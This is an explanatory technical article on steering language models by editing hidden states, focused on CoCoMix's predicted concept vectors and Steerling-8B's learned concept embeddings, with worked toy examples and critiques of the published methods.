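# Steering language models through predicted concept vectors mixed into their hidden states

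## Hidden states, concepts and steering: the background

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by altering the numbers it computes while running, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Usually a researcher takes a trained model, estimates which pattern of numbers goes with a topic or tone, and adds more of that pattern as the model runs. Two published designs instead prepare the model for steering during training. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes CoCoMix, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B. In both, the model learns to predict concepts partway through its computation and to use those predictions in producing text. An operator can later raise or lower a prediction and check whether the text changes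 accordingly.

### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most such models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. The model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that supplies the concepts for CoCoMix, has embeddings of 768 numbers and twelve layers. The hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token position at one layer.

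Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block computes, for each position, a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it, which is how the hidden state at "bank" comes to differ after "river" and after "savings". The feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Ferrando and colleagues describe its units as pattern detectors, each of which contributes a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly its pattern is present. Neither block replaces the hidden state; both add to it:

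new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take this view of transformers from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream matters for steering because a vector added from outside enters the sum in the same way as a layer's output, and all later layers compute with it.

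After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the last hidden state, LN is the rescaling and W is the matrix of token vectors.

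As a toy example, suppose that the last hidden state is (2, 1) and that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "website" with the vector (1, 0.5) and "stadium" with the vector (0.5, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, each token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so "website" gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and "stadium" gets 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.0. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 62 percent for "website" and 38 percent for "stadium".

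Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, meaning that it learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text in blocks rather than strictly one token at a time, but it still uses a matrix of token vectors to turn its hidden states into logits.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model learns more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and no single number belongs to just one of them. To separate these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, on the finished model's hidden states.

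The SAE has an encoder, E, which gives each of its many features a score for the hidden state at hand. An operation called TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder, D, then adds up one learned vector per surviving feature, each weighted by its score, to rebuild the hidden state:

c = TopK(E(h)),  ĥ = D(c)

Training adjusts E and D to minimize the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. According to *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), the SAE in effect selects K vectors from a large set and approximates the input with their weighted sum.

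For the hidden state (2, 1) used earlier, the encoder of an SAE with five features and K = 2 might produce the scores 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.2. TopK keeps the second and fourth scores and sets the rest to zero, giving (0, 1.9, 0, 1.1, 0). If the decoder's vector for feature 2 is (1, 0) and its vector for feature 4 is (0, 1), the reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) + 1.1 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 1.1), with a squared error of 0.02. The SAE thus describes the hidden state as a strong activation of feature 2 and a weaker activation of feature 4, rather than as two unnamed numbers.

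Real SAEs are far larger. The one that Tack and colleagues use keeps 32 features out of 32,768 at each token, for a hidden state of 768 numbers. It comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They preferred TopK to the older method of penalising large scores because TopK sets the number of active features directly and does not shrink all of them towards zero. They also trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. On a more forgiving measure, which compares the result with deleting the hidden state altogether, the same SAE scored 98.2 percent.

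Researchers call the features concepts because many of them are active on text that has something obvious in common. Madsen and colleagues mention well-known examples from earlier work, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and features for emotional states. Tack and colleagues go further and define every active entry of c as a concept. But the training objective only rewards good reconstruction with few features, and doesn't refer to meaning. People found afterwards that the features are often interpretable.

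So a feature has only a number at first. A person or a language model labels it later by looking at passages where the feature is active and guessing what they share. Concept 15687 in CoCoMix got the label "year/month related" this way. Such labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still got a high score from an automatic test, because the test mostly checked whether the label covered the cases where the feature was active and hardly penalised it for covering others. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

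A label can also fit the best examples but fail on others with the same meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces this to TopK itself. In the toy case above, rewording the sentence might raise the score of feature 1 from 0.3 to 1.2 while feature 4 stays at 1.1. Feature 4 would then drop to zero, even though its own score had not changed. The paper finds that these losses are concentrated in rare features and can be predicted from how close a feature's score is to the cutoff.

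For some of Steerling-8B's concepts, the labels came before the model's variables. Guide Labs built a library of labelled concepts and then trained the model to detect them. This still involves guesswork, but at a different point, because a language model wrote the labels and an automatic annotator decided which stretches of training text they applied to.

### Steering by adding a direction

Ordinary activation steering comes down to one line:

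h ← h + γ · v

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, v is a direction that stands for a concept, and γ is the strength. A positive γ is meant to make the concept more present in the text (amplification), and a negative γ is meant to make it less present (suppression).

With the toy numbers, let v be (0, 1), the direction of feature 4, and let γ be 1. The hidden state becomes (2, 2), both logits become 3.0, and the probability of "stadium" rises from 38 to 50 percent. At γ = 10, the logits are 7.5 and 12, and "stadium" gets 99 percent, which overrides the context's mild preference for "website". In a real model, an edit at an earlier layer has a less simple effect, because the remaining layers transform the altered state and attention carries it to later positions.

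*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a review of the author's own work, traces the term "steering vector" to a search for vectors that would each make an unaltered model produce one exact sentence. Subramani and co-workers then found such vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for sentiment. Later methods mostly get the direction from hidden states directly.

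Their examples, from a small GPT-2, already show the main practical difficulty, which is that steering strong enough to change a sentence can also make it repetitive. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1.0 and changed cleanly to "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" also stayed the same at low strengths, but then became "the taste is bitter and bitter" and degenerated into repetition.

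A deeper difficulty is knowing what v represents. Researchers estimate it from examples after training, and a different set of examples or a different method gives a different vector. A difference of averages also captures any other differences between the two sets of examples, such as length or subject. Detecting a concept in the hidden states does not resolve this, because a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can detect a concept perfectly even when the model does not use that information. Madsen and colleagues point to studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations. They have similar doubts about SAEs, citing recent work by Korznikov and others in which SAEs trained from different random starting points yielded different features, and random SAEs did as well as trained ones on some tests of causal editing.

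Guide Labs has an interest in this argument because it offers a competing design, and it overstates one part of the argument. Madsen and colleagues write that control without prompts is impossible in other existing models, but in the same discussion they list four earlier works that steer by adding vectors. An estimated direction can work. If adding v reliably makes reviews sound happier, then v has a causal effect on the text, whatever its origin. We still don't know whether the model itself relies on v when nobody is steering. If it doesn't, adding v may also cause changes that the operator did not intend and cannot predict.

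### Training the model to use its own concept predictions

The alternative is to train the model to predict which concepts are present or relevant and to use those predictions as input to its next steps. Editing a prediction then changes a quantity that the model already uses, so no direction has to be estimated after training.

Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix) trains GPT-2-style models of up to 1.38 billion parameters to predict which SAE concepts matter most for the next token from an intermediate hidden state. The model compresses the predicted concepts into a single concept vector and inserts it into the sequence as an extra position beside the token's hidden state.

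Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, rebuilds its last hidden state as a sum of learned vectors for more than 33,000 labelled concepts and a larger number of unlabelled ones, plus a remainder. To steer it, Madsen and colleagues scale one concept's learned vector to unit length and add it to the hidden states of the later layers.

The formula for steering Steerling-8B is therefore the usual one, except that the model learned v as one of its own parameters. This resolves the concern about estimating v, but its label may still not cover everything it represents. Madsen and colleagues discuss a failure they call concept leakage, in which a variable labelled "sports" also comes to carry information about gender. The model does use the variable, and the effect of an edit on the output scores may be exactly predictable, but raising "sports" also changes something the label does not mention.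 They also count an intervention as valid only if it stays within the range of values that training supports, and multiplying a prediction by ten may leave that range.

A model with readable internals may still be hard to correct. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, used Steerling-8B alongside a conventional model. According to its subtitle, the methods it tried could not correct errors despite near-perfect internal representations.

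### What to ask of an edit

Reliability is how often the target concept appears in the text after amplification, or disappears after suppression. One good example shows that an edit can work, but measuring reliability requires many prompts and many concepts, including concepts not selected for how well they steer.

An edit is specific if it changes the target concept and leaves the rest of the text's content alone. In the toy model, adding (0, 1) favoured "stadium" as intended, but it also raised the logit of "website" by half a point, because that token's vector has a component in the same direction. Such side effects are hard to rule out with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and thousands of overlapping concepts. Counting how often the target appears will not reveal them, so a test has to look for them deliberately.

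Fluency is whether the steered text is still grammatical, coherent and a continuation of the prompt. It trades off against reliability as the strength γ increases. A model steered too strongly may write "bitter bitter bitter", which expresses bitterness but isn't fluent, while an edit too weak to have any effect leaves the text fluent. A score for either measure therefore means little without the other's score at the same strength. Text can do well on both and still lack specificity, because steering may also have changed its subject, tone or facts.

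## How CoCoMix predicts concepts and feeds them back

Training a CoCoMix model takes two language models. The smallest pretrained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, produces concept labels for the training text. A new model then learns to predict the next token, and to predict GPT-2's labels from one of its own intermediate hidden states. After training, the new model no longer needs GPT-2 or the SAE, because it computes its concept predictions from its own hidden states.

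Tack and colleagues trained new models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages they chose to match GPT-2's training data. The main runs used 200 billion tokens, and all other experiments used 20 billion. Most of the ablations (comparisons that remove or replace one part of the design) used only the smallest model.

### From GPT-2's features to training labels

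At each token position, the SAE encodes GPT-2's hidden state at layer 6 of 12. c_pre denotes the SAE's raw scores, and c denotes those scores after TopK.

The 32 active concepts describe the text so far, and many of them may have little to do with the word that comes next. Tack and colleagues wanted labels that matter for that word, so they rank the concepts by an attribution score:

a = c_pre ⊙ ∇c [ −log p(next token | D(c), earlier hidden states) ]

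The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. To compute the score, the researchers replace GPT-2's layer-6 hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction D(c), run the remaining six layers, and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-2 gives to the actual next token. The gradient ∇c gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of c. Multiplying that rate by the entry gives a rough estimate of how much the corresponding concept contributes to the loss. One backward pass yields the estimates for all 32,768 concepts, whereas removing concepts one at a time would take a separate run for each.

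In the toy example from the previous section, the SAE reconstructed the hidden state as (1.9, 1.1), using feature 2 with the vector (1, 0) and feature 4 with the vector (0, 1). If these numbers go straight to the output, "website" has a probability of 60 percent and "stadium" has 40 percent. If the real next token is "website", the loss is 0.51, and its gradient is −0.20 for feature 2 and +0.20 for feature 4. The attribution scores are therefore 1.9 × −0.20 = −0.38 for feature 2 and 1.1 × 0.20 = +0.22 for feature 4. Removing feature 2 would raise the loss by 0.49, so the estimate of 0.38 has the right direction and roughly the right size. It is off because the gradient treats a curved function as a straight line.

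The sign of the score is odd. Feature 2 favours the correct token, but its score is negative. The published procedure selects the concepts with the highest values of a, so in this example it ranks feature 4, which favours "stadium", first. Taken literally, the formula would label each position with the concepts that count most against the correct token. This is surely not intended, since the paper describes the score as a measure of a concept's influence on the output. The literal reading also fits the steered samples less well, because amplifying a concept for site addresses produces site addresses. The code may reverse the sign or rank the scores by absolute size, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

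The formula uses the raw scores c_pre rather than c so that concepts outside the top 32 can still become labels. Feature 1 in the toy example had a raw score of 0.3, which TopK set to zero. If its decoder vector were (1, −1), its attribution would be 0.3 × −0.40 = −0.12. With c in place of c_pre, the attribution would be zero no matter how useful the feature was for the next token.

The four concepts with the highest attribution become the labels for that position. Each label is only the concept's index. It doesn't include how strongly the concept was active in GPT-2 or how large its attribution was, so the new model is trained to predict which concepts matter at a position, but not how much.

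When Tack and colleagues trained a 69M model on the most active concepts instead of those with the highest attribution, the attribution version was 17.5 percent more sample-efficient, meaning that it needed fewer training tokens to reach the same performance. The attribution labels depend on the next token, which the new model cannot see when it makes its prediction. A CoCoMix concept prediction is therefore partly a forecast of the concepts relevant to the next token, whereas an SAE feature in GPT-2 describes the text already there.

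The researchers also tested whether the SAE was necessary. They replaced the concept head with a small two-layer network trained to reproduce GPT-2's full hidden state, compressed its output into a vector, and inserted that vector in the same way. They tried three measures of error (absolute difference, squared difference and cosine distance), and performance dropped. They guess that the full hidden state contains a lot of noise that the SAE's concepts leave out.

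### The prediction head and the concept vector

The new model makes its concept predictions at layer 4 of 8 in the 69M version and at layer 6 of 24 in both the 386M and the 1.38B versions. A linear head, M, multiplies the hidden state h at that layer by a matrix and returns one concept logit for each of the 32,768 concepts:

z = M(h)

Training compares these logits with the four labels through a cross-entropy loss, the same kind of loss that language models use for the next token:

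L_concept = ¼ · Σ −log softmax(z)_i, summed over the four labelled concepts i

Because softmax probabilities sum to one, a concept can gain probability only if others lose it, even when the text clearly involves them all. At best, the head can give each of the four labels a probability of 25 percent.

Suppose five concepts have the logits 0.5, 2.0, −1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and, for simplicity, that concept 2 is the only label. Softmax gives concept 2 a probability of 56 percent, and the loss is 0.57. Adding 5 to all five logits changes neither number, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The concept loss therefore trains the head to score the labelled concepts above the others, but it doesn't give a logit of, say, 2.0 a fixed meaning.

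The next step does use the absolute values. After a second TopK, a learned matrix W and a learned offset b compress the surviving logits into the concept vector:

ĉ = W · TopK(z) + b

W has one column per concept, and each column has as many entries as the new model's hidden state. The concept vector is the sum of these columns, weighted by the logits that TopK keeps, plus b. If TopK keeps two entries in the toy example, its output is (0, 2.0, 0, 1.0, 0). With (0.5, 0.1) as column 2, (−0.2, 0.4) as column 4 and (0.1, 0) as b, the concept vector is 2.0 × (0.5, 0.1) + 1.0 × (−0.2, 0.4) + (0.1, 0) = (0.9, 0.6). Adding 5 to every logit would leave the concept loss unchanged but change the concept vector to (2.4, 3.1).

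The paper doesn't specify how many logits this second TopK keeps, but its parameter count implies 32, as in the SAE. If so, at least 28 of the 32 concepts in each concept vector are not among the four that GPT-2 selected as labels for that position. Some will be near misses, such as a concept that ranked fifth by attribution, and others will be wrong. Tack and colleagues do not report how often the head's highest logits match the labels, so the proportions are hard to know.

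The columns of W are new vectors that CoCoMix learns, not the SAE's decoder vectors. The decoder vectors have 768 entries to match GPT-2's hidden states, while the new models' hidden states have 512, 1,024 and 2,028 entries. Concept 15687 in CoCoMix is linked to concept 15687 in GPT-2 only through the labels. The new model learns to raise the concept's logit where GPT-2's feature mattered, and it separately learns which vector the logit should contribute.

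The two kinds of learning come from different parts of the joint loss, which the researchers sum over all positions:

L = −log p(next token | hidden states and concept vectors so far) + 0.1 · L_concept

The concept loss affects only the head M and the layers below it, which come before the logits. W, b and the later layers learn from the next-token loss alone. As the formulas stand, the next-token loss also reaches M, since the surviving logits pass through W. Training therefore pushes the concept logits both to rank GPT-2's labels highest and to take whatever values help predict the next token. Nothing in the loss stops a logit from carrying extra information if that lowers the next-token loss, which is the leakage problem that Madsen and colleagues describe. The link to GPT-2's labels gives some protection, but with a weight of 0.1 on the concept loss, it is hard to say how much.

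### Insertion, not addition

The name Continuous Concept Mixing makes it easy to think that the model adds the concept vector to the hidden state, as ordinary activation steering does. The main CoCoMix model doesn't do this. It places the concept vector in the sequence as an extra position, so that the remaining layers receive

h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂, …, h_t, ĉ_t

instead of h₁, h₂, …, h_t. A passage of 1,024 tokens, the longest these models can take, becomes 2,048 positions from the prediction layer onwards. This happens in the middle of the network, even though the paper sometimes refers to the token vectors at that point as "embeddings".

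Addition was an alternative that Tack and colleagues tried on the 69M model:

h ← h + ĉ

Adding the concept vector to the hidden state beat ordinary next-token training, but inserting it as a separate vector did better. The researchers published the comparison as training curves and gave no number for the difference. Their explanation is that a separate vector lets the model recognise the concept explicitly and use it better.

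In the toy example, adding the concept vector (0.9, 0.6) to the hidden state (2, 1) gives the later layers the single vector (2.9, 1.6). A different pair could have the same sum, so the sum doesn't determine which pair produced it. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, training can keep token information and concept information in mostly separate directions, so the loss of detail need not be severe. Every block after the prediction layer still works on a hidden state that already includes the concept vector.

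With insertion, the later layers receive (2, 1) and (0.9, 0.6) at separate positions. Each attention head computes separate weights for the token's position and the concept's position, so it can give the concept vector a large weight in one context and almost none in another. Later tokens can also attend directly to earlier concept vectors. This flexibility probably helps prediction, but it makes the effects of an edit harder to anticipate, because the effect of a changed concept vector on other positions depends on how strongly they attend to it.

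The order of the two vectors also matters, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The formula puts ĉ_t after h_t, but the description of the ablation puts the concept vector before the token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If ĉ_t comes after h_t, the token's position never receives its concept vector, so a next-token prediction that uses ĉ_t must come from the concept vector's position. The residual stream that ends in the next-token scores would then start from the concept vector and receive the token's information through attention. If ĉ_t comes first, the prediction can come from the token's position, which can draw on the concept vector through attention. The loss formula fits the first arrangement, since it makes the prediction depend on all hidden states and concept vectors up to and including position t. The paper does not state which position the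 model uses to predict the next token.

Insertion gives the model an extra position, and so more computation, at every token, while addition does not. Some of insertion's advantage might therefore come from the extra computation rather than from keeping the concept separate. Testing addition together with a blank extra position would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers only tested blank positions without concepts.

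### Does the model use the concept vector?

Editing a concept logit can affect the text only if the later layers use the concept vector. A model could learn to predict concepts well without using the vector it builds from them. Several ablations give indirect evidence of whether the later layers use it.

Tack and colleagues trained versions of the 69M model with only one half of the design. With concept prediction but no insertion, the model has the extra loss but never receives the concept vector, and perplexity falls modestly. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. At a perplexity of 25, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.) With insertion but no concept loss, the model has the additional parameters and positions, but nothing ties its logits to GPT-2's concepts, and it improved very little. Combining prediction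 and insertion worked better than prediction alone.

The simplest explanation for these results is that the later layers get something useful from the concept vector once its contents are connected to GPT-2's concepts. Insertion alone hardly helped, so its benefit probably doesn't come only from the extra positions. Combining insertion with concept prediction also helped more than would be expected if concept prediction only improved the early layers, as any useful additional training task can.

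The test of blank positions uses an existing technique called pause tokens, which are learned vectors that contain no information about the text but give the model extra positions for computation. The researchers inserted one for every input token, at the same layer as CoCoMix's concept vector, to keep the amount of computation comparable. CoCoMix did better throughout training. It also outperformed a version that combined pause tokens with knowledge distillation, in which the new model learns to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. So what the extra position contains seems to matter, not just having one.

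A more direct experiment would take the finished model, replace its concept vectors with zeros or with vectors from unrelated text, and measure how much worse its predictions get. The 2025 paper doesn't include this test. Its ablations compare models trained differently, and they show that training with concept vectors produces a better model on average, but not how much the finished model depends on the vector at any one position or on any one concept within it.

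Tack and colleagues calculated the length (the Euclidean norm) of each column of W in the 386M model and found that 5.8 percent of the columns, or about 1,900 of the 32,768 concepts, had a length below 0.01. A concept with a column this short contributes almost nothing to the concept vector unless its logit is very large, so steering with it would have little effect.

The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned to ignore concepts that don't help, and suggest that this could be why a small model's concepts can help a larger one. They may be right, but the training method provides a more mundane explanation. A column receives a learning signal only when its concept survives TopK, while the optimiser's weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the model has used it. The column of a concept that almost never survives would therefore drift towards zero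 even if the concept would have been useful. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often each of the 1,900 concepts appeared among the surviving logits, which the paper doesn't report. A length above 0.01 rules out one way in which an edit could fail, but it doesn't mean that the concept is useful.

### Gains and costs

In the largest models, with 1.38B parameters, CoCoMix matched the perplexity that ordinary training reached on held-out OpenWebText after 200 billion tokens, but used about 43 billion (21.5 percent) fewer tokens. Tack and colleagues report that after the full 200 billion tokens, CoCoMix's perplexity on this text was 0.2 to 0.7 lower than that of ordinary training, depending on model size. Changes in accuracy on multiple-choice tests were less regular, ranging from a loss of half a point on one test of social reasoning to a gain of 5.7 points on WinoGrande,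 which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

The shorter runs of 20 billion tokens also include knowledge distillation. The table averages perplexity over three sets of text and accuracy over five tests.

| Model size | Training method | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Average perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | Next token only | 25.3 | 61.8 | 42.7 |
| 69M | Distillation | 25.2 | 58.5 | 42.8 |
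| 69M | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| 386M | Next token only | 16.3 | 24.2 | 46.8 |
| 386M | Distillation | 16.4 | 23.4 | 47.0 |
| 386M | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 21.4 | 47.5 |
| 1.38B | Next token only | 14.3 | 18.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.38B | Distillation | 14.2 | 18.5 | 49.1 |
| 1.38B | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 18.1 | 49.7 |

CoCoMix has the best average in every comparison, but most of the margins are small, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. The largest improvement, a 2.8-point drop in average perplexity at 386M, comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity fell from 26.3 to 19.3. Perplexity on the other two datasets fell by less than a point each. CoCoMix also does slightly worse than ordinary training on a few tests, such as the Arc-Easy science questions at 69M.

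GPT-2, the teacher in the distillation comparison, is smaller than the 386M and 1.38B models and so weaker than they are. When Tack and colleagues followed the 386M model through training, distillation helped at first but fell behind ordinary training as the new model overtook its teacher. This was clearest when they trained on mathematical web pages, which differ from GPT-2's training data. CoCoMix kept its advantage in both cases. GPT-2's concepts apparently remain useful to a model that predicts text better than GPT-2 does, though nobody has published a test of this beyond 1.38 billion parameters.

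To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the competing models wider hidden states (624 numbers instead of 512 at the smallest size), so that every model uses the same number of parameters per token. At 69M, the concept head has 32,768 × 512 weights, or 16.8 million, which is about a quarter of the total. The computer also has to store all of W, which is just as large, but only 32 of its columns count toward the total because the model uses no more than that at any one position.

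CoCoMix needs more computation per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, because its later layers process twice as many positions. The paper says only that CoCoMix needs more computation than ordinary training and less than pause tokens, but the published dimensions allow a rough estimate. In the 1.38B model, each token passes through six layers alone, and then the token and its concept vector both pass through the remaining eighteen. This makes 42 passes through a layer, against 24 for an ordinary model. After allowing for the ordinary model's slightly wider layers, the concept head and the final step that scores the vocabulary, CoCoMix does about 1.6 times as many multiplications per token. It reaches the same perplexity with 21.5 percent fewer training tokens, but by this count it still needs 25 to 30 percent more computation in total. The true figure is likely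 to be higher, since the count leaves out the comparison of positions in attention, which grows faster than the length of the sequence.

The smallest model needs proportionally less extra computation, about 17 percent per token by the same estimate, because the concept vector passes through only four layers and the competing model is much wider. Unofficial online notes on the conference paper by Tack and colleagues list consistent figures of 3.37 × 10¹⁸ operations for CoCoMix and 2.88 × 10¹⁸ for ordinary training, at 69M parameters and 20 billion tokens.

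The conference version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, about a year after the 2025 preprint. In its abstract, Tack and colleagues describe the same method and claim the same advantages, but they no longer list pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix consistently outperforms. They mention only ordinary next-token training and knowledge distillation. The pause-token experiment may still be in the paper. The unofficial notes give perplexities at the smallest model size of 25.3 for ordinary training, 25.1 for pause tokens and 24.7 for CoCoMix. If those numbers are right, adding blank positions, as pause tokens do, accounts for about a third of CoCoMix's gain over ordinary training at that size.

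In the notes, the attribution formula also has c in place of c_pre. If the conference paper made that change, any concept that TopK set to zero would have an attribution of zero, and the labels would nearly always come from GPT-2's 32 active concepts. The notes look machine-written, so this could equally be a copying error. The rest of the design is the same in both accounts, including the four labels per position, the weight of 0.1 on the concept loss and the insertion of the concept vector as its own position.

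## What amplifying or suppressing a concept changes in the computation

To steer a CoCoMix model, an operator picks one concept and multiplies its logit by a constant, which Tack and colleagues set between −10 and 10. The model then turns the edited logits into a concept vector as usual, using TopK and the matrix W, and inserts that vector into the sequence. In Steerling-8B, the operator's main edit is to add a vector to the hidden states before the model predicts concepts from them.

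### Multiplying a CoCoMix logit

Suppose the prediction head gives four concepts the logits (3, 2, 1, −1), and TopK keeps two of them, whereas the real model keeps 32. Let w₁ to w₄ be the four concepts' columns in W, and b the learned offset. The table shows the results with no edit and with four different edits.

| Edit | Logits after the edit | After TopK | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1, −1) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3w₁ + 2w₂ + b |
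| Concept 3 × 4 | (3, 2, 4, −1) | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 3w₁ + 4w₃ + b |
| Concept 1 × −10 | (−30, 2, 1, −1) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2w₂ + w₃ + b |
| Concept 4 × 10 | (3, 2, 1, −10) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3w₁ + 2w₂ + b |
| Concept 4 × −10 | (3, 2, 1, 10) | (3, 0, 0, 10) | 3w₁ + 10w₄ + b |

Multiplying concept 3 by 4 brings it into the concept vector and pushes concept 2 out, because TopK keeps a fixed number of concepts. In the real model, the concept pushed out is the weakest of 32, so the loss is probably small. Any positive multiplier below 2 leaves concept 3 outside the top two and changes nothing. Tack and colleagues used multipliers no higher than 10, so they could not have brought in a concept whose positive logit was less than a tenth of the TopK cutoff.

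Multiplying concept 1 by −10 deletes it. TopK replaces the value −30 with zero before it reaches W, and concept 3 takes the free place. Any multiplier below one third, including 0 and −1, would give the same concept vector. In ordinary activation steering, by contrast, a larger negative strength pushes the hidden state further in the opposite direction. A negative multiplier in CoCoMix can make the model stop predicting "aggressive tone", but it can't make the model predict the opposite of an aggressive tone.

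The deletion is also only partial, because the token's own hidden state stays in the sequence beside the concept vector. If the prompt is about law and the operator deletes the law concept, that hidden state still contains information about law that later layers can use.

Multiplying a concept's logit by 10 raises it only if the logit is positive. Concept 4 has a negative logit, so multiplying it by 10 moves the concept further from the top two, while multiplying it by −10 makes it the strongest concept. Because the head computes each logit anew at every token, the sign can change, and a fixed multiplier of 10 could amplify a concept at one token and have no effect at the next.

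### Why the zero point matters

The concept loss doesn't support reading a negative logit as a prediction that the concept is absent, because the loss would be the same if all four logits were 5 higher, at (8, 7, 6, 4), or 5 lower, at (−2, −3, −4, −6).

Multiplication has very different effects in the three cases. With logits (8, 7, 6, 4), multiplying concept 4 by 4 gives 16 and puts it first, whereas the same edit had no effect on the original logits. With (−2, −3, −4, −6), TopK keeps the two largest values, −2 and −3. Multiplying concept 1 by 10 then gives −20, so an edit meant to amplify the model's highest-ranked concept would remove it.

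The next-token loss gives zero some meaning, because a logit of zero adds nothing to the concept vector. Training may therefore keep the largest logits well above zero, in which case multiplication would mostly work as intended. Tack and colleagues don't report how many logits are positive at a typical token, so it is hard to tell how often the sign problem occurs.

The researchers took the idea of multiplying from work by Templeton and others on SAE features, where, unlike with these logits, zero means that a feature is inactive. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the logit to a chosen value above the cutoff instead. The researchers' comparison with GPT-2 may already do something similar. They describe that edit as increasing the concept's activation in the SAE. If the feature is inactive, this requires adding or setting a value, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

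All these results follow from the published formula, assuming the operator edits the logits before TopK. The paper's wording fits this order, since it describes multiplying an entry of z, and TopK acts on z. If the multiplication came after TopK, multiplying concept 1 by −10 would give −30w₁ + 2w₂ + b. This would reverse concept 1's contribution, but no multiplier could bring in concept 3, because TopK would already have set it to zero. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the order in the released code.

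### What the later layers receive

GPT-2-style models rescale the vector at each position before every attention and feed-forward block, so these blocks respond mainly to its direction. Multiplying a concept's logit by 10 therefore doesn't make the concept ten times as influential. In the unedited toy example, concept 1 supplies 3 of the 5 units of weight in the concept vector, or 60 percent. Multiplying its logit by 5 raises this to 88 percent, and multiplying by 10 raises it to 94 percent. Most of the change in direction has happened by a multiplier of 5, and going to 10 mainly reduces the remaining concepts' share, from 12 to 6 percent.

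The length still matters in the residual stream, because the layers add their outputs to the vector without rescaling it first. If the concept vector is very long, those outputs change it only slightly, so that position carries the amplified concept through the rest of the network.

Amplifying or suppressing a concept cannot change any other concept prediction in the same pass through the model. In the 386M model that Tack and colleagues steered, the head predicts concepts at layer 6, and the concept vectors enter the sequence only after that layer. Later tokens can attend to an edited concept vector in layers 7 to 24, but their concept predictions change only if the edit leads the model to write a different word.

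### Adding a direction to Steerling-8B's hidden states

Steerling-8B has one learned embedding, K_c, for each concept c. Madsen and colleagues scale this embedding to unit length and add it to the hidden state h at every masked position, at every layer from a chosen layer L onward:

e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖

h ← h + γ · e_c

The vector is added only at masked positions, where the model has not yet chosen a token. The model fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the released software package. It starts with the positions where it is most confident. At the beginning of a block, all 64 positions receive the vector. Once the model has filled in 48, only the remaining 16 do. The prompt never receives the vector.

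*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that restricting steering to masked positions matches training, where the model predicts only at those positions. Nguyen adds that the steering fades as the text fills in, which helps preserve the text's quality. It still influences later words, because attention carries the content of the first words, chosen under steering, to the positions still masked.

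To combine several concepts, Madsen and colleagues add their embeddings and scale the sum to unit length. A concept with a longer embedding therefore gets a larger share of the result. If two perpendicular embeddings have lengths 5 and 1, the combined direction contains 0.98 of the first unit direction and 0.20 of the second.

### How strong the push is

The same γ changes the output more for some concepts than for others, because their directions align differently with the vectors of the vocabulary tokens. Madsen and colleagues correct for this by finding the token whose logit the direction raises most, and choosing γ so that this increase equals a fixed target τ:

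γ = τ / peak(e_c), where peak(e_c) is the largest value of e_c · W_y over all tokens y

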